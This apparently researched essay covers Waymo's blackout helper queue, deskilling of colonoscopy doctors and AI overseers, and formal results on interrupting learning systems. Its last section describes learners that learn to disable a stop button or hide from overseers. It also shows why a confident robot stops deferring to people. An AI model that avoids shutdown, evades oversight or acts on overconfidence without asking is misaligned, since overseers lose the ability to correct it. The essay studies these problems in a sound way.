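The backlog appears abruptly as requests become more frequent. If the cars drove for ten minutes between requests, the same 40 helpers could just about keep up. With six minutes of driving between requests, the average wait exceeds four minutes, and with three, it exceeds seven. Stopped cars can also make the backlog worse by blocking lanes, which leads other cars to request help more often.

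The example doesn't estimate the real delay, because the 829 cars were not all in the area at once and Waymo hasn't published how many helpers were working that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000, as of February.

A queue also doesn't explain why the car at the substation was blocking traffic at 2:20 PM, well before the surge in requests. Waymo doesn't say why requests rose at 5 PM, five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set at about that time, so darkness and evening traffic may have contributed.

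### One cause, hundreds of requests

Staffing that is generous on an ordinary day can fail completely in a blackout. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 829 cars normally asks for help once per hour of driving. At 30 seconds per request, about seven helpers are busy on average. The requests have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked van or a closed lane, so they rarely bunch together, and the number of busy helpers typically varies by only two or three. Twenty helpers would almost never all be busy at once, and employing 40 would look wasteful.

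In the blackout, all the cars have the same reason to request human help. If each one does so after six minutes of driving, answering promptly takes 64 helpers on average. A manager who assumed the requests were independent would have thought it practically impossible to need that many.

A larger fleet makes the problem harder to see. With four times as many cars, ordinary ups and downs in requests for help partly cancel out, so the manager could keep the same safety margin with about 54 helpers, or 16 per thousand cars instead of 24. But a blackout affecting the whole fleet would require 255 helpers.

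Better driving software has a similar effect. Waymo told Markey that improvements had reduced the number of requests per mile and that staffing would change accordingly. The company forecasts demand by city, time of day and expected mileage. This makes sense for everyday work, but it may leave fewer people available when a shared cause makes every car request help at once.

At a city hearing on March 2, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company could add helpers as demand rose. It evidently couldn't add them fast enough on December 20, and at the hearing Waymo had no figure for how many people it had since hired to handle surges.

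The blackout also strained the city's staff. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58% more. Waymo's hotline kept dispatchers waiting while they were handling this extra load. SFMTA describes an earlier warning sign from June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

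### Why stopping is not always safe

The braking calculation in the previous section guarantees that a vehicle won't hit what is in front of it, but it doesn't cover an ambulance coming up behind.

A minimal risk condition is the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that if a car simply pauses in a moving lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than the one Waymo claims.

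Stopping may be acceptable for one uncertain car on a quiet street, because other drivers go around it and a helper soon gets it moving again. The risk grows when many cars stop together, because they block each other as well as other traffic. Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout. A helper may need to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the software treats each car as a separate case.

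The order in which helpers answer requests also matters, because if they go by arrival time, a car blocking an ambulance could wait behind hundreds of cars at empty junctions. Smith has seen companies manage such queues badly, and suggests this can cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone. He was speculating about Waymo, but SFCTA reports that the company has since created a system to decide which problems to handle first.

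A better fallback is for the car to leave the traffic lane and park. Waymo directed its cars to do this after it suspended service. But a car can only park if there is a free space and traffic is moving enough to reach it, so the company has to give the order before the streets jam. The car should also be able to park without help because, as Smith points out, a power cut that took down the wireless network would prevent it from contacting human staff.

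### Whether Waymo should have stopped sooner

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

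The timing mostly supports him. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged, and the city received the most reports in the two hours after that. Cars remain on the streets after rides end, because each one still has to cross junctions without working traffic lights to reach a depot, or wait for someone to fetch it, so stopping early helps much more than stopping late. Waymo had been recalling some cars since 3 PM, though for a different reason.

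Waymo's best defence is that its cars had coped for five hours. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo post from that December, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the same confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. If Waymo suspended service whenever a few signals failed, it would strand passengers for little benefit. People also needed rides that evening. One resident told Fortune that he had called an Uber to the airport because his train station was closed, and that the driver had to swerve around five Waymos outside his home.

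A rule based on the number of requests would have avoided both mistakes. Waymo has since installed an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. If such an alert had led Waymo to suspend service at 5:10, the suspension would have come 45 minutes sooner. That probably wouldn't have helped the ambulance, which set out at 5:14, but there would have been fewer cars on the road for the rest of the evening. The alert only helps Waymo notice a problem sooner, though, and someone still has to be willing to stop a profitable service on a busy Saturday.

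### Fewer questions for people

Waymo's other main remedy is to mark an area as blacked out. The cars can then attribute dark signals to the outage, and they request confirmation less often. In the queue example, the response time returns to about 30 seconds if cars drive for 12 minutes between requests instead of six. Doubling the number of helpers to 80 would have about the same effect, but would be harder to arrange at 5 PM on the Saturday before Christmas.

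This remedy restores service by removing human checks. Waymo describes the checks as a precaution from its early days that it is now adjusting to the size of its fleet. That could be a sound engineering decision or a convenient one, depending on how often a helper prevents a mistake, how bad the mistake would be, and how much harm waiting for help causes.

On a normal day, a 30-second pause does little harm, so even a check that rarely catches anything may be worth having. During the blackout, the same check may do more harm than good if it holds up hundreds of cars for several minutes each and one of them is blocking an ambulance.

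The benefit of the check is harder to judge. Suppose the 40 hypothetical helpers give 4,800 answers an hour. If one answer in 1,000 prevents a dangerous crossing, they prevent nearly five an hour, and removing the check would be reckless. If only one in 100,000 does, they prevent about one every 21 hours. Waymo could estimate the real rate by recording what each car would have done without the answer, then having experts review the cases where the helper disagreed with the car.

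No such figure is public. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence, because in some of them a helper had probably confirmed that the car could go. Even if every crossing had been safe, independent and made without help, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 2,300.

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a helper answers. This suggests that many requests are unnecessary, but Waymo's statement covers every kind of request, including checks on whether a car is clean. Human answers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, describes a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A helper had given the car incorrect information, which it could have rejected but didn't.

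Fewer checks seem justified at an ordinary dark junction if Waymo has tested the decisions its cars make there without human help. They are harder to justify where a police officer is directing traffic by hand, as officers did that night, or where an emergency vehicle is approaching. A blackout marker doesn't show whether either is present. Because it changes how every car in the area behaves, a wrong marker could also make hundreds of cars less careful at once.

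### What Waymo would not disclose

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Waymo has released little data. On January 9, its representative refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled or when, calling the information a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, the company published the figures for cars and stops in a filing that also argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's new rules to address.

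In March Waymo apologised to the city and took responsibility for "communication gaps". But it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of helpers to cars was, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Two weeks earlier it had published worldwide figures of 70 helpers and 3,000 cars. It would be more useful to know how many helpers were on duty on December 20 and how often cars request help. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their cars request help, but none of them answered that question.

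Some of this information could reveal business plans to competitors, but that is a weak reason to withhold where and for how long cars stopped on public roads, which anyone nearby could have recorded. The city wants this data to plan for emergencies, for example to learn whether cars tend to stall near fire stations.

### New rules and new shared causes

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand evidence that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Similarly, San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with city agencies, including some on the road.

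California's new rules address part of this problem by requiring companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). These emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

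The 30-second rule applies to the hotline, where the city's dispatchers lost much time, but it doesn't limit how long a car can wait for a helper. A company can answer the phone quickly and still be slow to move a stuck car, and a car told to leave can't do so if traffic has boxed it in. During the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 PM asking companies to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo was still blocking the street at 5:43.

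Three days after the rules took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after the July 4 fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing. Again, one cause had affected many cars at once, but a blackout marker could not help with a traffic jam.

*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole during a flood on November 18, blocking one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half. It had pulled over about ten times, and he could no longer reach customer support. He guessed that too many people were calling. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet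 beforehand. It paused service at around 11 AM, about 40 minutes after these two incidents. This was a better response than in December, but Waymo still paused service only after cars were stuck.

The state can also restrict a service without closing it. From November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban was unrelated to the blackout, but a similar partial limit, such as a cap on the number of cars a company may run during an emergency, could keep requests for help within what its helpers can handle.

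On November 23, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before a forecast storm (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). This is close to the early stop that Koopman had called for 11 months earlier. Waymo could not do the same for a substation fire or an earthquake, because these come without a forecast and the cars will already be on the road.

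## Colonoscopy with AI: whether people can still take over

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had too few people to answer requests from its cars. A hospital can have a doctor beside every machine and still cope badly without the machine, if the doctors have become worse at the work it does. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work because they understand it best. That leaves people with the rare, hard cases nobody knew how to automate, and takes away the practice that used to prepare them.

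More reliable automation makes the problem worse because operators get less practice at taking over. An operator who has to rescue a machine once a week gets about 50 chances to practise a year. If engineers make the machine 50 times more reliable, the operator gets one. The rest of the time, the operator watches a machine that is nearly always right, and people find it hard to stay alert while doing that. Strauch, who reviewed the influence of Bainbridge's paper, credits her with foreseeing problems that later led to accidents.

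### The Polish study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the video live and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

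Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The examination date determined whether the system switched itself on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

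Adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were therefore 31% lower after the system was introduced. From a starting rate of 28.4%, that corresponds to a detection rate of about 21.5% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 26%).

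The doctors more likely changed their habits of attention than forgot what an adenoma looks like, since three months seems too short for someone with 28 years' experience to forget that. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on the system are less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI assisted them, and another in which physicians got worse at finding breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support.

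### Other explanations for the drop

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both age and sex, but they split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. For more than a third of the patients, they didn't know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

The doctors' workload also increased. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the intestine, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

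Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, but reply that very experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time for reasons other than AI, and that the larger share of men should have raised detection. This fairly answers worries about slow trends, but doesn't address the workload.

Another reason for doubt is a supplementary result showing that, on days when the system was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Trials suggest that AI should have raised the rate well above 28.4%. Either the doctors had declined so much that the system's help no longer made up for it, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, was lowering detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues take the low detection rate without AI as a sign that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because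 doctors in the comparison group may have become worse through using it on other days.

The drop was also larger among the five women doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The centre with the highest initial rate also had the largest fall. Some of this may be chance, because unusually high rates tend to be lower when measured again. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), although the numbers were small.

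Detection fell at all four centres, but nobody can tell how much of the fall AI caused. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The researchers who ran the study later wrote that they had meant to generate a hypothesis rather than settle the question, and the study can do little more than that.

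### What AI adds while it is on

The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a 2025 analysis that pooled 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants and found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% relative to ordinary colonoscopy. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about comparison groups, the real gain is smaller.

A large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), avoids this difficulty. It covered veterans' hospitals and clinics, some of which were randomly selected to receive AI devices. The 42 sites with devices had 269 doctors, and the 97 without had 547 (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others (GI & Hepatology News, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts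 adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). Doctors at the comparison sites had no device to become dependent on, so lost skill can't explain the difference.

Not every trial finds a benefit. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, highly experienced doctors did equally well with and without AI. Finding more adenomas matters less if most of the extra ones are tiny. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown AI reducing cancers or deaths. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of US health records in which the rate of cancers appearing between examinations was nearly half the rate under earlier practice. But that analysis, like the Polish one, compares different periods.

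Suppose AI adds 4 points when it is on, as in the American study, and costs 6 when it is off, as in the Polish one. If it is off for a fraction f of examinations, the average change in detection is

4 × (1 − f) − 6 × f = 4 − 10f

A hospital then does better on average with AI unless the system is off for more than 40% of examinations. If the system fails one day a month, the average hardly changes. On these figures, removing AI to protect doctors' skills would do more harm than good. But patients examined on the day the system fails get worse care than they would have had before the hospital bought it.

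### Norway and Japan in 2026

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study appeared in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

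| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group became significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Dependence on AI might therefore be a temporary habit that fades once people have to manage alone. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors' attention changed rather than their knowledge.

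The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't exclude a loss nearly as large as Poland's. AI also didn't measurably help these doctors, and if they ignored it, they were unlikely to come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

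Okumura and colleagues also found no loss in a three-year study in which doctors used AI for some procedures and not for others. They write in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that doctors with high detection rates kept up their improved performance in later procedures without AI. They also urge caution, and three years is again long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

### Programmers, accountants and pilots

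Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a randomised trial in which Anthropic researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and had half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors. Randomisation makes the trial better evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it tested learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. The result is most worrying for the people who will have to oversee these systems in ten years and may never have done the work themselves.

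Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied a case closer to Bainbridge's problem. Accountants lost access to an automated (non-AI) system they had used for more than ten years, and found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Pilots are the classic example of people expected to take over from automation they normally rely on. AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reports an official estimate that automation is used for 90% of flight time. At an event covered by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to handle any malfunction by flying manually, yet normally has them use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

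Recovering from a failure takes more than manual skill. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists the findings of Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of how automation helped and hindered crews in 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Some automated systems counteracted the pilots' attempts to fix a problem. Others hid a fault elsewhere by compensating for it, until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. The X-15's adaptive controller had hidden failures from its pilots in much the same way.

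Crews also had trouble telling which system controlled what. Changes in the automation's settings could be hidden or poorly communicated, and the automation sometimes handed control back to the pilots late and abruptly. False alerts prompted wrong actions, and too many alerts at once hid the important ones. Yet the crews were central to resolving the trouble, mostly by changing which automated systems were on and what those systems were doing. The set includes only cases that had already gone wrong, so it can't show how often automation prevents accidents. It does suggest that a pilot who can fly well by hand may still fail if partly working automation is interfering.

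### Overseeing AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and summarises the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers have to follow an agent's plan, tool use and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. After approving many harmless requests, people stop reading closely. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

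The paper also describes a danger specific to systems that learn from their users. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, an approval from a tired reviewer counts as much as one from a careful reviewer. Training then favours whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful. This loop is a conjecture, since the paper reports no experiment on it. It could arise in Cursor's Composer, because users who check its edits less will also object less.

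One reply is that people have always given up skills to machines, and rightly. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, compare AI with calculators and autopilots. A doctor who puts less effort into spotting polyps may put more into inspecting hard-to-see parts of the intestine or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. That seems right, but someone has to work out which skills those are, and they can change when the AI changes.

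### When the overseer's picture is out of date

A good overseer knows where a system tends to fail and looks hardest there. The Norwegian doctors used one version of their software throughout, so they could learn where it tended to fail. An update can make this knowledge wrong even if it improves the system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients each have one growth, 50 flat and 50 raised. The old version of an AI system misses 20 flat growths and 5 raised ones. The doctor has learned this and searches mainly for flat ones, catching 80% of the flat growths the system misses but only 20% of the raised ones. A new version misses 5 flat growths and 15 raised ones.

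| | Found by AI | Added by doctor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 75 | 17 | 8 |
| New version, doctor unaware | 80 | 7 | 13 |
| New version, doctor informed | 80 | 13 | 7 |

After the update, the AI finds five more growths, but the doctor and the AI together find five fewer. A developer who tested only the software would release the update as an improvement. If the doctor knows about the change and searches mainly for raised growths, the doctor and the AI together find more than they did before the update.

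Doctors are slow to learn from experience how reliable the software is, because a missed growth causes no visible problem at the time. It may be found years later as a cancer, and by then the hospital may have replaced the software several times. Programmers get quicker feedback from crashes and failed tests, but a model updated as often as Composer was in March 2026 could change again before they had learned how it behaves.

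### Practice, drills, planted errors and notices

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. But in the Polish study, 47% of the examinations analysed after AI was installed took place without it, and detection fell in those examinations. Either AI caused the fall and working without it every other day or so was not enough to prevent it, or AI didn't cause the fall and the case for compulsory practice is weaker. Longer stretches without AI might work better, which would fit the Norwegian result, but neither study compared different schedules. Practice might also help more if doctors found out what they had missed, for example by having the AI check a recording afterwards.

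When doctors practice without the AI on patients, they can miss adenomas they would have found with it. If a hospital switches the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 examinations and the detection rate in those 100 falls by 4 percentage points, about four more patients leave with an undetected adenoma. Practice in a simulator avoids these misses, provided that the skill carries over to patients.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This would have exposed the Polish decline while it was happening, but only for the doctors as a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor, a hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in three months, so the second 820 would take one doctor about six years.

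Drills let people practise the takeover itself. The best argument for them comes from cases where people lacked practice, such as the Cloudflare engineers who had to use an unfamiliar emergency route in 2019. Such cases show the harm that a lack of practice can do, but not how much a drill helps or how soon its effect wears off. The findings of Rayo and colleagues suggest that drills should include automation that is still running and giving misleading signals. This is harder to handle than the emergency a flight crew prepares for by practising only with everything switched off.

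Planted errors, which the R-BED framework uses to evaluate oversight, could also help to maintain it. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training if they miss known mistakes in an agent's output. Of the proposals, this one measures oversight most convincingly, but it takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%. Planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the current version of the system makes, so someone has to renew them after updates. In colonoscopy they would have to go into recorded videos, because hiding a real warning from a doctor could harm the patient. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested whether the method keeps reviewers alert, and they warn that employers could misuse the results to judge staff.

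Notices of changed behaviour are easy to send, and the table above shows how much a good one could help. Hidden changes confused crews in the aviation cases, which supports sending notices, but those cases also show the risk of sending too many. A notice that a new version is "more accurate" would not have helped the doctor in the example, who needed to know that the misses had moved from flat growths to raised ones. To provide that information, the developer has to compare the two versions' errors by type before release. If updates came as often as Composer's, a user would get nearly five notices a day and would soon stop reading them. Developers could send a notice only when the pattern of errors has shifted, or group their changes into fewer releases. Fewer releases would give overseers time to get to know each version, but would also leave known faults in use for longer.

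## Stopping a system that learns: two formal results and OpenAI's halt procedure

A doctor who distrusts a colonoscopy system can switch it off without changing its software. But switching off a system that learns while it works can change what it does next, because the interruption becomes part of the data it learns from. If stops reduce the system's reward, then over enough trials training favours behaviour that makes stops less likely, even if the system has no instinct for self-preservation.

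*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, only to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes.

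The result is worse if the robot can reach the switch. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a program that moves around a grid and earns its reward on one blue square. If people use the stop button during training, the program eventually learns to go to the button, disable it and return to the square, because this earns more reward.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that the simple remedy, deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If stopped episodes don't count, a robot heading for a bad result does better by getting itself stopped. Cursor's broken tool calls are an example of this problem.

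### Two learning rules and one button

Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard methods of reinforcement learning, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table with a value for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward the system can expect from then on. After every step, the method moves the value of the last action a little towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + discount × value of the best next action

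Sarsa target = reward + discount × value of the next action actually taken

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a step brings no immediate reward and leads to a place where continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and an operator stops the system there half the time. Q-learning's target is always 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best action, which is continuing. Sarsa's target is 9 when the system continues and 0 when the operator stops it, so it averages 4.5. If another route without an operator is worth 6, Sarsa learns to take that route, while Q-learning still takes the one where the operator can stop it.

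This works only if the button changes the system's action and not the result of that action. Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change of policy, so the system takes the action "stop" as if it had chosen to. The poor result then lowers the value of stopping and leaves the value of carrying on unchanged. If someone picks up the robot while it is carrying a box, the result of carrying the box changes, and Q-learning updates the value of that action.

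### What the theorem promises

A learner is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it ends up with the behaviour that would earn the most reward if it were never interrupted again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes this as neither seeking nor avoiding interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it if its update target uses the action that the system's own policy would have picked, instead of the one the interruption imposed.

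They also prove a weaker version, in which the loss disappears only on average over time, for an idealised learner too powerful for any real computer to run. This was their answer to the worry that a superintelligent system would resist being shut down. It shows that great ability doesn't make resistance inevitable, but it doesn't show that the systems people build will accept being stopped.

The proof for Q-learning needs several conditions:

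- The world has a finite number of states, and the system can always get from any one of them to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The system keeps trying every action in every state forever, while its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.
- The button sometimes fails. The chance that a press takes effect may approach 100% but reach it only in the limit.

The last condition is strange for a safety device, but it is needed because the system can learn the value of 10 in the example only from occasions when it carried on. If the button worked every time, there would be no such occasions. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

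Real machines also violate the first condition, since a robot that falls off a cliff can't go back and try again. And the theorem assumes that the world's rules stay fixed, although Orseau and Armstrong say the problem matters most for a system that keeps adapting to a changing environment. The guarantee is about long-run behavior, so it provides little assurance about a new system.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also assumes that the operator has designed a correct reward, which leaves out reward hacking, a common reason to stop a system. A safely interruptible learner with a faulty reward will go back to the same behaviour after every stop, because it learns nothing from being stopped.

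### Learners the theorem doesn't cover

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly rather than through a table of values, can easily be made safe to interrupt. The question matters more now than in 2016 because developers train language models this way. Composer's training formula, given earlier, is a policy gradient, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods among those that aren't safely interruptible without modification.

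Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the Q-learning result to any interference with a system's actions. They show that a method's response to interference depends on whether its calculation includes that interference. Researchers had previously explained the contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning, described earlier for Composer, but one on-policy version of Sarsa also ignores interruptions. Methods that search for the highest total reward include the interference in their calculation, so they can learn to hide from an overseer, disable a switch in advance, or choose actions that get past a filter.

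A learner that ignores interference also fails to learn to avoid damaging itself. A damaged motor changes the robot's actions, just as a stop button does, and the learning rule handles both the same way.

Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar difficulty with scheduled stops. If maintenance begins at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if it acts as though nobody will ever stop it again.

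### The off-switch game

People usually press a stop button because something is going wrong, and a learner that ignores the press discards that information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that a stop is evidence about what the person wants.

The game has one robot and one person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

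Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 to the person, with equal odds. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the robot waits, a person who knows which case it is will allow the good action and block the bad one:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot therefore gains 5 by leaving the decision to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to someone who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This gain requires the person's choice to depend on whether the action is good. If shutdowns were random, the robot would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

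### How learning removes the reason to defer

Now let the robot learn until it is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Suppose the person also makes the wrong choice 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth

0.99 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.02 × 10 = 9.70

The person would stop a few bad actions but block more good ones, so the robot does better by not asking. In general, if p is the chance that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better only when 1 − p is greater than e, meaning when the robot is more likely to be wrong than the person.

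| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.7 |

Learning moves the robot down this table. The person's error rate may get worse in the meantime, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

A robot that has learned what people want may be right to defer to them less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. They prove that a robot certain of a person's wishes has reason to defer only if that person never errs.

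The danger is that the robot will be overconfident. If it believes the action is 99% likely to be good when the true figure is 90%, it acts without asking and gets 8.0 on average, when asking would have got 8.8. It also misses the answer, which is the one thing that could have corrected its belief. A robot that learned as hastily as the refund agent described earlier would stop asking long before it should.

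High stakes partly preserve the robot's incentive to defer. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10, then even at 99% confidence, acting is worth −0.1 and deferring is worth about 9.5. So as the robot learns, it would stop asking routine questions before dangerous ones, provided it can tell them apart.

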